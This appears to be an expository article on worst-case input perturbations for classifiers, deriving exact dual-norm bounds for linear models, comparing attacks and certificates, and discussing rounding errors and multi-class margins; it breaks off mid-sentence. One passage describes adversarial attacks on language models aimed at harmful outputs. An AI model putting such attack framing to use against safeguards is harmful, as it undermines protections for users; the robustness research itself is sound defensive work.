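# Worst-case bounds on input perturbations for linear and non-linear classifiers

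## The problem, the notation and two kinds of bound

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, email or sensor reading, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and pick the class with the highest score. Worst-case analysis concerns how far a small input change of limited size can move a score, and whether that is far enough to change the class.

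Interest in the question grew after 2013, when Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group independently showed that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input make trained classifiers err. Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After a noise pattern scaled by 0.005 is added, the network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes such inputs as the worst-case version of ordinary noise, easy to compute but unlikely to arise by chance unless the noise is large.

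How hard it is to find the worst case depends on the classifier. For a linear score, the exact answer is a short formula involving a second norm, called the dual norm. For common neural networks, the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow.

### Scores, margins and budgets

Let x be the input, written as a list of numbers. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. If a network gives a cat photograph the scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and −1 for "truck", its margin is 0.9 against "dog" and 5.1 against "truck". The classifier is right if its margin against every other class is positive. With only two classes, a single score f(x) is enough, and its sign decides the class. This score can be viewed as the difference between two class scores.

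Two very small classifiers make it possible to compare methods by number. One is linear:

f(x) = 3x1 − 4x2, evaluated at x = (1, 0.5), where the score is 3 − 2 = 1.

The other is a neural network with two hidden units. Each unit computes a linear function of the input, its pre-activation z, and passes on ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so that negative values become zero:

f(x) = 3 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 0.5), evaluated at x = (0, 0).

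The pre-activations there are −0.5 and 0.5, so the first unit outputs 0, the second outputs 0.5, and the score is 2.5. The positive class is correct in both examples, so the score is also the margin. The linear score has the same slope everywhere, but the network's slope changes whenever a unit switches on or off, which a small change to the input can cause.

A perturbation δ is a list of numbers added to the input x to give x + δ. The budget ε is the largest size δ may have, measured by a norm. For finite p, the p-norm of δ is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute values of its entries. For p = ∞, it is the largest of those absolute values. For example, δ = (0.3, −0.4) has a 1-norm of 0.7, a 2-norm (ordinary Euclidean length) of 0.5 and an ∞-norm of 0.4. Of these three norms, a budget of 0.45 allows this perturbation only under the ∞-norm.

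The perturbed inputs within the budget form a ball around x, whose shape depends on the norm. In two dimensions, the ball is a diamond for the 1-norm, a circle for the 2-norm and a square for the ∞-norm (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*). For the same ε, the diamond fits inside the circle and the circle inside the square, so the ∞-norm allows the largest set of perturbations.

In an image, each entry is the brightness of one colour channel at one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. An ∞-norm limit of ε lets every entry change at once, each by at most ε. A common choice of ε is 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale used in image files. A 1-norm limit restricts the total change, which an attacker may spread over many pixels or concentrate in a few. The 2-norm lies between these, since squaring makes one large change count for more than many small ones with the same total.

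The differences between the norms grow with the number of entries. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries. Changing every one by 8/255 gives an ∞-norm of about 0.03, a 2-norm of about 1.74 and a 1-norm of about 96. Changing a single entry from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 in all three cases. This is almost 32 times the ∞-norm budget of 8/255 but well within a 2-norm budget of 1.74, so a budget must be stated together with its norm.

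### One question in two forms

The central problem is a minimisation. Fix the classifier, the input, the norm and the budget, and find

m(ε) = the smallest margin at x + δ, over all δ with norm at most ε.

When there are several classes, we solve this problem for each incorrect one and keep the lowest result. If m(ε) is positive, no permitted change to the input can alter a correct prediction.

One can also look for the robust radius, the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class, without fixing a budget. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines it for two classes as the smallest 2-norm of a change that switches the sign of the score, counting a score of exactly zero as a switch.

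For a correctly classified input, finding the robust radius is equivalent to being able to decide whether any given budget is safe. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so m(ε) can only fall or stay level as ε grows. The robust radius is the budget at which m(ε) first reaches zero, so a budget is safe if it is below the radius. Conversely, a test for whether a budget is safe can be used to find the radius by bisection, which repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining range and keeps the half that must contain the radius. If the radius is between 0 and 1, ten tests locate it to within a thousandth. The radius does not give the value of m(ε) at other budgets. To find those values, one looks for the smallest change that lowers the margin to some level other than zero.

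*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists both forms, summarised over a test set, as the usual measures: the average worst-case loss at a fixed budget, and the average or median distance to the nearest error. Fixing one budget is convenient but can mislead. According to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), a ranking of models at one budget may not hold at a slightly larger or smaller one, yet 12 of 22 papers on robustness at three recent conferences gave results for a single budget only.

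### Bounds from above and from below

When nobody can compute m(ε) exactly, it is still possible to trap it between two numbers.

An attack searches for a harmful perturbation within the budget. The worst-case margin can be no higher than the margin the attack reaches, so an attack gives an upper bound on it. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can push the margin below a stated value, which is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case margin.

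The linear example illustrates both kinds of bound under the ∞-norm with a budget of 0.1. A simple attack raises x2 from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves x1 unchanged, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.6, so the worst-case score is at most 0.6. A crude certificate gives a lower bound. Neither weight is larger than 4 in absolute value, and neither input can move by more than 0.1, so the score can fall by at most 2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.8. The worst-case score is therefore at least 0.2. Since 0.2 is positive, the prediction is safe at this budget, even though the exact minimum is still unknown.

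If we double the budget to 0.2, neither method determines whether a perturbation can change the classification. The attack lowers the score to 0.2, which is still on the correct side, and the certificate guarantees only that the score stays above −0.6. Either the attack was too weak or the certificate was too loose, but we can't tell which from these two numbers.

For the robust radius, too, a successful attack gives an upper bound and a certificate gives a lower bound. Li and colleagues describe attack and verification as approaching the true robustness from opposite sides. The labels are reversed in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, where Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measure the largest change in the output instead of the smallest margin, so attacks give the lower bound and certificates the upper. They also note that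 the gap between the two bounds is often large.

A weak attack is a more serious problem than a loose certificate, because it makes a bad classifier look safe, while a loose certificate only makes a good classifier look worse than it is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that three follow-up papers showed to be less robust than first reported. Random testing is even weaker. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials of a system that fails one time in a billion have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure.

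### Soundness, completeness and certified accuracy

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a budget and tries to certify the input. It is sound if it never certifies an input that can be misclassified within the budget. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either certifies the input or finds a counterexample. The crude linear certificate above is sound but incomplete, because it is inconclusive at a budget of 0.2. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the distinction in terms of errors, with soundness ruling out missed violations and completeness ruling out false alarms.

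A complete verifier that runs out of time leaves some inputs unresolved, just as an incomplete one does, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out. Other verifiers are probabilistic and may wrongly certify a vulnerable input with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.

A certificate for the predicted class shows that the prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. Brau and colleagues stress that a confidently wrong model can have a valid certificate that its prediction will stay wrong throughout a neighbourhood. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite robust radius but is useless. Conversely, Fawzi and colleagues construct a task, telling images of vertical lines from images of horizontal ones, in which a linear classifier makes no errors but can have an arbitrarily small robust radius,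 because it uses a faint difference in overall brightness instead of the direction of the line.

The standard measure is therefore certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and a verifier certifies at a given budget. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. An attack fools it on 30 of those, and a sound verifier certifies 45 of the remaining 60. Certified robust accuracy is then 45%, accuracy under attack is 60%, and true robust accuracy on this test set lies between them. Resolving the other 15 images would take a better attack or a tighter proof.

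### Whether a norm ball is the right set of changes

All of this assumes that the perturbed input stays within a ball, which is reasonable in some settings. Suppose a classifier reads ten thermometers, each accurate to half a degree. The true temperatures then lie in an ∞-norm ball of radius 0.5 around the readings, and a certificate at that radius proves that measurement error cannot change the predicted class. Rounding error is bounded in the same way, since storing brightness in 256 levels moves each entry by at most 0.5/255. For images more generally, the case for a small ball is that a slight change to every pixel should not turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

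Many changes that look harmless fall outside any small norm ball. Shifting an image of alternating black and white pixel columns sideways by one pixel changes every entry by the full range from 0 to 1, although a viewer would hardly notice. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, name small rotations and translations as natural changes that norm balls do not capture, and Mądry and Kolter report that a rotation combined with a translation is enough to fool leading vision models of the time. A reworded sentence may share few words with the original and mean the same thing. Images at the same 2-norm distance from a reference picture can also differ greatly in appearance, with some looking almost identical to it and others badly damaged.

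Gilmer and colleagues used these observations to criticise the research programme itself. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They also tested a leading defence for handwritten digits, built to withstand ∞-norm changes of 0.3. When they changed only the background pixels, by any amount, the defence failed on every image, though the digits stayed legible. They needed a median of six attempts to cause an error by drawing a random line across the image.

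Defenders of the norm-ball model usually concede most of this. Carlini and colleagues call the model "highly limited", but argue that a classifier that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for robust image classifiers, likewise treats robustness to small p-norm changes as necessary but not sufficient. The model also allows precise claims that can be refuted. A single counterexample disproves "No change of ∞-norm at most 8/255 alters this label", whereas "This classifier resists realistic manipulation" cannot be tested until somebody specifies which manipulations count.

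The reply seems right about what the ball is useful for, but it does not answer the security objection. Goodfellow and others proposed the p-norm problem as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues report that by 2018 the best solutions mostly optimised the p-norm measure directly and did not seem to carry over. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still describe the toy problem as largely unsolved.

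They also explain why the ball has no obvious counterpart in attacks on language models. An image classifier should keep the label "cat" for a particular picture of a cat, and the norm bound prevents an attacker from swapping in a picture of a dog, which would not show a classification error. A language model should never produce certain harmful outputs, whatever the prompt, so there is no original input for the attacker to stay close to.

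## A two-class linear classifier: the exact answer for every norm

A two-class linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each entry of the input x by a fixed weight, summing the products and adding a constant, the bias. The score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, b is the bias and w·x = w1x1 + w2x2 + … is the sum of the products. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) are two common ways of fitting w and b to data, and they choose different weights.

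If we add a perturbation δ to the input, the score becomes

f(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ + b = f(x) + w·δ.

Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, whatever x and b are. In the example classifier f(x) = 3x1 − 4x2, raising x2 by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.4 at every input. So we only have to find how large w·δ can get when the norm of δ is at most ε, rather than search around each input separately.

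### Hölder's inequality and the exact bound

Two numbers p and q, each between 1 and ∞, are Hölder conjugates if 1/p + 1/q = 1, with 1/∞ counting as 0. The number 2 is its own conjugate, 1 pairs with ∞, and 3 pairs with 1.5. Hölder's inequality, which Leonard James Rogers found in 1888 and Otto Hölder a year later, states that for any such pair

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p,

where ‖w‖_q is the q-norm of w and ‖δ‖_p is the p-norm of δ.

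The proof for p = ∞ uses the fact that no entry of δ exceeds the ∞-norm of δ in absolute value. The sum of the products w_iδ_i is therefore at most that norm times the 1-norm of w, which is the sum of the |w_i|. The same argument works for p = 1 with w and δ exchanged.

For 1 < p < ∞, the proof starts from the inequality ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q, which holds for all positive numbers a and b. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms. Applying this to a^p and b^q with weights 1/p and 1/q gives log(a^p/p + b^q/q) ≥ log(a^p)/p + log(b^q)/q = log(ab).

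We rescale w and δ so that ‖w‖_q and ‖δ‖_p are both 1, then set a = |δ_i| and b = |w_i| and sum over all entries. The left side is at least |w·δ|, and the right side is 1/p + 1/q = 1. Undoing the rescaling multiplies both sides by ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, which gives the inequality.

The two sides are equal if |δ_i|^p is proportional to |w_i|^q for every entry and all the products w_iδ_i have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. Since q/p = q − 1, this means that |δ_i| is proportional to |w_i|^(q−1). An attacker can always build such a δ and scale it to norm ε. The bound is therefore attainable, and the largest possible change in the score is exactly

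ε‖w‖_q.

The dual norm of w is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1, so this argument has also shown that the dual of the p-norm is the q-norm. For an input in the positive class, the worst-case score is

m(ε) = f(x) − ε‖w‖_q.

The worst-case score falls linearly as the budget grows and reaches zero at the robust radius, |f(x)|/‖w‖_q. The perturbation δ attains this worst case, and Hölder's inequality proves that no perturbation within the budget can lower the score further, so the attack and the certificate give the same value. Computing it takes one pass through the weights.

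The size of the score alone does not determine robustness. Multiplying w and b by 10 makes both the score and the worst change ten times as large, so the radius stays the same.

Chan (2020), in *Min-Distance Attacks*, a lecture for a machine learning course, derives the same result by solving for the radius, the size of the smallest change r that brings the score to zero, so that w·r = −f(x). The usual method of setting derivatives to zero fails for the ∞-norm, which is not differentiable everywhere. Chan instead uses Hölder's inequality to show that the ∞-norm of r must be at least |f(x)|/‖w‖_1, and then checks that a multiple of sign(w) attains this bound, so it is the minimum.

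The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the robust radius is the distance from x to this boundary. The formula for that distance is older than the study of adversarial examples. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) fits a plane between two sets of points using a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane under any norm.

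### The worst perturbation under each norm

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the perturbation that raises the score most has the entries

δ_i = ε × sign(w_i) × |w_i|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1),

where sign(w_i) is 1, −1 or 0. Reversing every sign gives the perturbation that lowers the score most. For p = 2 the formula becomes ε·w/‖w‖_2, so each entry moves in proportion to its weight.

The solution is simpler at the two extremes, p = ∞ and p = 1. For p = ∞, the perturbation is ε·sign(w). Each entry with a nonzero weight changes by the full ε, however small the weight, because the norm limits each entry separately. For p = 1, the norm limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the best attack applies all of ε to an entry with the largest absolute weight. Between these extremes, lowering p raises the exponent q − 1 and shifts more of the perturbation onto entries with large weights.

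The table applies this to the example classifier at x = (1, 0.5), where the score is 1.

| Norm of the budget | Dual norm of w = (3, −4) | Worst perturbation at ε = 0.1 | Score afterwards | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |
| 3 | about 5.58 | about (−0.073, 0.085) | about 0.44 | about 0.179 |
| 2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | (−0.06, 0.08) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
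| 1 | 4 | (0, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.25 |

Under the ∞-norm with a budget of 0.1, the exact worst-case score is 0.3, between the crude certificate's lower bound of 0.2 and the simple attack's score of 0.6. At a budget of 0.2, where those two methods were inconclusive, the exact worst-case score is 1 − 0.2 × 7 = −0.4, so the prediction is not safe. The attack did not produce a negative score because it moved only one of the two entries.

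Each of these perturbations is the smallest only in its own norm. To reach the boundary, the 2-norm solution moves the input by (−0.12, 0.16), whose ∞-norm of 0.16 exceeds an ∞-norm budget of 1/7. The ∞-norm solution moves it by (−1/7, 1/7), whose 2-norm is about 0.202, slightly more than the 2-norm solution's 0.2.

The worst perturbation is not always unique. Under the 1-norm, if several weights tie for the largest absolute value, any split of the budget between them works equally well. Under the ∞-norm, an entry with zero weight can move anywhere within the budget without affecting the score. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) writes every worst-case input under the ∞-norm as x − ε·s, where s is a subgradient of the 1-norm at w, so s_i equals sign(w_i) if w_i is nonzero and can be any number from −1 to 1 if w_i is zero.

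### Ellipsoids, sparse changes and other budgets

The dual norm is defined for any norm, not only the p-norms, and the worst change in the score is always ε times the dual norm of w. *Robust linear optimization under general norms* (2004) gives the corresponding result for linear programming, where the problem's coefficients are uncertain and an arbitrary norm describes the uncertainty.

If the inputs to a linear classifier are thermometer readings, and thermometer i can be wrong by at most a_i degrees, the largest possible change in the score is the sum of a_i|w_i| over all the thermometers. An inaccurate thermometer therefore has little effect on the score if its weight w_i is small enough.

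Suppose feature i has a scale s_i, and the budget limits the 2-norm of the rescaled perturbation u to ε, where u_i = δ_i/s_i. The allowed perturbations then form an ellipsoid, which is a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. Since w_iδ_i = (s_iw_i)u_i, this is the ordinary 2-norm problem with s_iw_i in place of w_i, and the worst change is ε√(Σ_i s_i²w_i²).

If the example classifier's inputs have scales 2 and 0.5, the rescaled weights are 6 and −2, and their 2-norm is √40 ≈ 6.32. At ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is about (−0.19, 0.016), which lowers the score from 1 to about 0.37. It changes x1 far more than x2 because x1's scale is four times as large, even though x2 has the larger weight in absolute value before rescaling.

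A tilted ellipsoid describes perturbations in which features tend to move together. We can write its points as δ = Su, where S is a matrix and u has 2-norm at most ε. Then w·δ = (Sᵀw)·u, so the worst change is ε times the 2-norm of Sᵀw, where Sᵀ is the transpose of S.

A similar substitution works for a classifier that compresses its input with a matrix W and then applies a linear score with weights u, as in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025). The whole classifier is linear in x with weights Wᵀu, so its robust radius is the margin divided by the 1-norm of Wᵀu for an ∞-norm budget, or by the 2-norm of Wᵀu for a 2-norm budget. The formula also applies to the last linear layer of a neural network, and *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses it this way for training, but the budget then limits changes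 to the network's internal representation, not to its input.

A limit on the number of changed features needs separate treatment because this count is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation does not change the count. If the size of each change is unlimited, an attacker can shift the score by any amount using one feature with a nonzero weight. If the attacker can change at most k features, each by at most ε, the worst attack moves the k features with the largest absolute weights by ε each in the harmful direction. This changes the score by ε times the sum of the k largest |w_i|.

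If an attacker can change at most k features, each by at most ε, the worst change in the score is ε times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. With weights 5, −3, 2, 1 and −1 and k = 2, for example, it is 8ε. The result is the same as for a 1-norm budget of ε when k = 1, and the same as for an ∞-norm budget of ε when k equals the number of features. If the attacker instead has a 2-norm budget of ε to spread over at most k features, the worst change is ε times the 2-norm of the k largest weights in absolute value.

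The sparse perturbations do not form a convex set, because an average of two of them can change more than k features. With a linear score, the effect of a weighted average of perturbations is the weighted average of their effects, which never exceeds the largest one. We can therefore add all such averages to the set without changing the worst case. The enlarged set consists of every δ with ∞-norm at most ε and 1-norm at most kε. This is the ball of a norm, so the dual-norm rule applies.

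### Many small changes in many dimensions

Under the ∞-norm, every additional entry with a nonzero weight increases the worst-case change in the score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes this effect for a score with n weights whose average absolute value is m. The score can change by up to εmn, which grows in proportion to n for fixed ε and m. If every weight has absolute value m, the worst-case change is εm√n under the 2-norm and εm under the 1-norm, regardless of n in the latter case.

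If an image has 3,072 entries and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, an ∞-norm budget of 8/255 lets a single entry change the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them together can change it by 0.96. To reach 0.96, every entry's change must push the score in the same direction. If each entry instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is about 0.017, smaller by a factor of √3,072 ≈ 55. A classifier that is very stable under random noise can therefore still be fragile in the worst case.

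Goodfellow and colleagues used this calculation to challenge the view that adversarial examples came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. They argued that a linear model with enough inputs can have the same weakness. As evidence, they trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing the direction according to the sign of its weight, the error rate rose to 99%.

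In logistic regression, the predicted probability rises with the score, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also lowers the probability most. The sign perturbation is therefore exactly optimal under the ∞-norm, but it is only an approximation for the neural networks that Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked with it. The 99% error rate is more informative than an ordinary attack result because no stronger attack exists within the budget of 0.25, so the roughly 1% of digits that the model still classified correctly are provably safe at that budget.

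That budget is large, about eight times the 8/255 commonly used for colour photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the altered digits easily. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reply that the perturbations are plainly visible and look roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. The perturbations that fool deep networks on photographs are often invisible and look like random noise. Tanay and Griffin therefore think the digit experiment does little to explain why deep networks fail.

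Tanay and Griffin also dispute the argument from dimension. They point out that if the typical size of weights and pixels stays the same, the original score w·x grows in proportion to n, just as the worst change does, so their ratio stays constant. They tested this by enlarging the digits to 200 by 200 pixels, about 51 times as many pixels, and training a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits required a perturbation with a 2-norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases.

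They also built a problem with 10,000 pixels in which the linear classifier is not fragile. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The SVM learned weights close to zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and at that point a person could not tell the class either.

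The radius is |f(x)|/‖w‖_q, which explains the disagreement. High dimension shrinks the radius only if the dual norm ‖w‖_q grows faster than the score |f(x)|. In the enlarged digits, the new pixels mostly duplicate their neighbours, so both grow together. The result is different when a classifier combines many weak, noisy features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which most features have mean η in one class and −η in the other, with noise of standard deviation 1.

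Let η be 0.1 and let the classifier add up the features. With one feature it is right about 54% of the time, and with 1,000 it is right about 99.9% of the time. Its robust radius under the ∞-norm is the absolute value of the features' average. This is typically about 0.7 for a single feature but close to 0.1 for 1,000, because the noise averages out. An attacker can therefore change the decision of a very accurate classifier by shifting each feature by about a tenth of its standard deviation. Tanay and Griffin are right that dimension alone does not make a linear classifier fragile, but more dimensions allow a classifier to become accurate by relying on features that are individually easy to overwhelm.

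### Changes that leave the true score alone

In the black-and-white problem, a perturbation large enough to change the prediction also changes what the image shows. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, distinguish such cases from real mistakes by the model. They assume that a second linear score, with weights v, determines the true classes, and they call an attack consistent if it changes the model's prediction but leaves v·x unchanged.

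A consistent perturbation satisfies v·δ = 0, so w·δ equals (w − νv)·δ for every number ν. By Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| is then at most ε‖w − νv‖_q, and choosing the best ν gives the bound ε min_ν ‖w − νv‖_q. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that this bound is exact. For their classifiers, which have no bias, a consistent attack exists if and only if ε min_ν ‖w − νv‖_q ≥ |w·x|.

Suppose the true weights for the example classifier are v = (1, −1). A consistent perturbation must then move both entries by the same amount t, which changes the score by 3t − 4t = −t. Under the ∞-norm, the radius rises from 1/7 to 1. This radius grows as the model's weights get closer to a multiple of the true weights, and if they are an exact multiple, no consistent attack of any size exists.

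Keeping the true score fixed is a stricter condition than keeping the true class fixed. In the example, the unrestricted worst perturbation moves the input from (1, 0.5) to about (0.857, 0.643). The true score falls from 0.5 to about 0.21 but is still positive, so the true class stays the same and the model is wrong at a budget of just over 1/7. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a lower bound on vulnerability to class-preserving attacks, with the ordinary robust error as the upper bound.

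They also calculate what happens as the dimension n grows, for normally distributed inputs and a model whose weights match the true ones only partly, with random errors. For a fixed budget under any p-norm with p above 1, the probability that a consistent attack exists approaches 1. Under the 2-norm, for instance, the inputs have length about 1 whatever the dimension, but the change needed to flip a prediction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The conclusion differs from Tanay and Griffin's because the scores in this model do not grow with dimension as they do for the enlarged digits. Models with few nonzero weights can also behave differently.

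### Rounding errors

The formula is exact for real numbers, but rounding can make the computed radius too large. The example classifier has an ∞-norm radius of 1/7 = 0.142857…, which a machine working with three decimal places would store as 0.143. The perturbation (−0.143, 0.143) is within the stored radius, but it lowers the score to 1 − 7 × 0.143 = −0.001 and changes the class.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that the same thing happens with the 32-bit and 64-bit numbers that ordinary software uses. They computed the 2-norm radius |w·x + b|/‖w‖_2 for linear classifiers and found perturbations within it that changed the prediction, so the computed radius was not a sound certificate.

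Rounding also affects the computed norm of the perturbation, so Jin and colleagues counted successes under two rules. The lenient rule compares the computed norm with the computed radius. The strict rule instead uses a guaranteed upper bound on the true norm, so that an error in computing the norm cannot produce a false success.

They tested 10,000 random linear classifiers at each dimension up to 100. The success rate rose with dimension, since more arithmetic accumulates more error, and then levelled off at around 50% under the lenient rule and 5% under the strict rule. The ceiling is 50% because rounding is about as likely to make the radius too small as too large, and the attacker can exploit the error only when the radius is too large.

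Trained classifiers were less vulnerable. Jin and colleagues trained 45 linear SVMs, one for each pair of MNIST digits. Under the lenient rule, they found violations for 44 of them, and the classifier that separates 1s from 5s had the highest success rate, 23.24%. Under the strict rule, they found violations for 11, and the rate never exceeded 0.16%.

The violations are usually tiny. For one digit, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925 and the perturbation that changed the class had a computed norm of 333.6087764918924. An attacker gains practically nothing from a difference in the thirteenth decimal place, but the certificate is still unsound.

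No fixed safety margin subtracted from the radius can cover the rounding error for every classifier. In an artificial example with weights of 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ and inputs and a bias of 3.3 × 10⁹, the rounding error in the radius reached the order of 1,000, so a margin of 0.1 would be useless. The relative error is still minute because the radius is above 10¹⁶.

Jin and colleagues propose rounded interval arithmetic instead. The program stores a lower and an upper limit for every number, and at each step it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The final interval therefore contains the true radius, so its lower end is safe to report. With three decimal places, 1/7 becomes the interval from 0.142 to 0.143. At a budget of 0.142, the worst-case score is still positive, at 0.006.

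With this method, the success rate against the random linear classifiers fell to 0% at every dimension, under both rules. Jin and colleagues prove that the method works for any certificate that a program can compute using operations with sound interval versions. They also found rounding violations in certificates for neural networks, but tested the method only on linear classifiers.

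## Linear classifiers with several classes and limited inputs

A linear classifier with more than two classes computes one linear score for each class, f_j(x) = w_j·x + b_j. The margin of the correct class y against a rival class j is

f_y(x) − f_j(x) = (w_y − w_j)·x + b_y − b_j.

This margin is a linear function of x with weights w_y − w_j, so by the two-class result the most that an attacker with a p-norm budget of ε can lower it is exactly ε‖w_y − w_j‖_q. The worst margin over all rivals is therefore

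m(ε) = min over j ≠ y of [f_y(x) − f_j(x) − ε‖w_y − w_j‖_q].

Each rival class can be considered separately without weakening the result, because a misclassification requires only one rival's score to reach that of the correct class. The robust radius is therefore the smallest value of (f_y(x) − f_j(x))/‖w_y − w_j‖_q over the rivals j. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) derives a lower bound on the radius for any classifier with continuously differentiable scores, and notes that the bound equals this minimum for linear classifiers.

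The example classifier f(x) = 3x1 − 4x2 can be one of the margins in a three-class problem. Suppose the classes are A, B and C, with no biases, and A is correct at x = (1, 0.5).

| Class | Weights | Score | A's margin | A's weights minus the rival's | Radius under the ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.5 | | | |
| B | (−1, 3) | 0.5 | 1 | (3, −4) | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |
| C | (2, −2) | 1 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

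C has the second-highest score, but a smaller perturbation can change the prediction to B. At ε = 0.1, the worst-case margin is 0.3 against B and 0.4 against C, so m(0.1) = 0.3. An attacker who targeted only C would overestimate the radius by a factor of 3.5.

Su, Li and Cui (2022), in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*, give an explicit expression for the smallest 2-norm perturbation for a multi-class SVM. It moves x straight to the nearest boundary between y and another class. Two classes tie at that point, so in practice Su, Li and Cui add a tiny amount to the perturbation to cross the boundary.

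They also consider a single perturbation δ that an attacker adds to every input. With two classes, this perturbation shifts every score by the same amount, w·δ, so it can push inputs across the boundary in only one direction. If the classifier assigns 60% of a dataset to one class and 40% to the other, no single perturbation can change more than 60% of the predictions.

### Why separate bounds on each score are too pessimistic

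A shortcut is to bound each class's score separately and compare the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of each rival. This allows the margin to fall by ε(‖w_y‖_q + ‖w_j‖_q), which is at least ε‖w_y − w_j‖_q and can be much larger.

At ε = 0.1 in the three-class example, A's score can fall by 0.3, to 1.2, and C's can rise by 0.4, to 1.4. The separate bounds therefore cannot rule out C overtaking A, although the exact worst margin between them is 0.4. A's score falls that far only under the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1), and C's rises that far only under (0.1, −0.1), so no attacker can cause both changes at once. For A against B, the separate bounds give the exact worst margin, because the perturbation that lowers A's score most also raises B's score most.

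The shortcut is also sensitive to changes in the weights that don't affect predictions. If we add 100 to the first weight of every class, all three scores rise by 100x1 and every margin stays the same. The pairwise formula still gives the same answer, but the separate bounds become useless.

### The worst value of a loss

Training against the worst case usually requires the worst value of a loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on one example. The multi-class hinge loss is max(0, 1 − the smallest margin), so its worst value is max(0, 1 − m(ε)). *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* gives this closed form. In the example, the worst value rises from 0.5 to 0.7 at ε = 0.1.

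Cross-entropy, the most common loss for classifiers, depends on all the margins together:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−margin against j)), summed over the rivals j.

With two classes, the attacker has only one margin to minimise, but with more classes, the perturbation that reduces one margin the most may increase another, so the attacker has to find the best compromise.

The loss is a convex function of δ, which makes it easy to minimise but hard to maximise. It reaches its maximum over the ∞-norm ball at a corner, where every entry of δ is ε or −ε, but a search that moves in the direction of increasing loss may stop at a corner where the loss is below its maximum. The two-dimensional example has four corners, so we can check them all. The loss is 0.680 at the original input, and its maximum is 0.828, at (−0.1, 0.1). An image with 3,072 entries has 2^3,072 corners, which is too many to check.

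*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* rewrites the problem as a search over probabilities p_k for the classes instead of over perturbations. The worst loss is the maximum over p of

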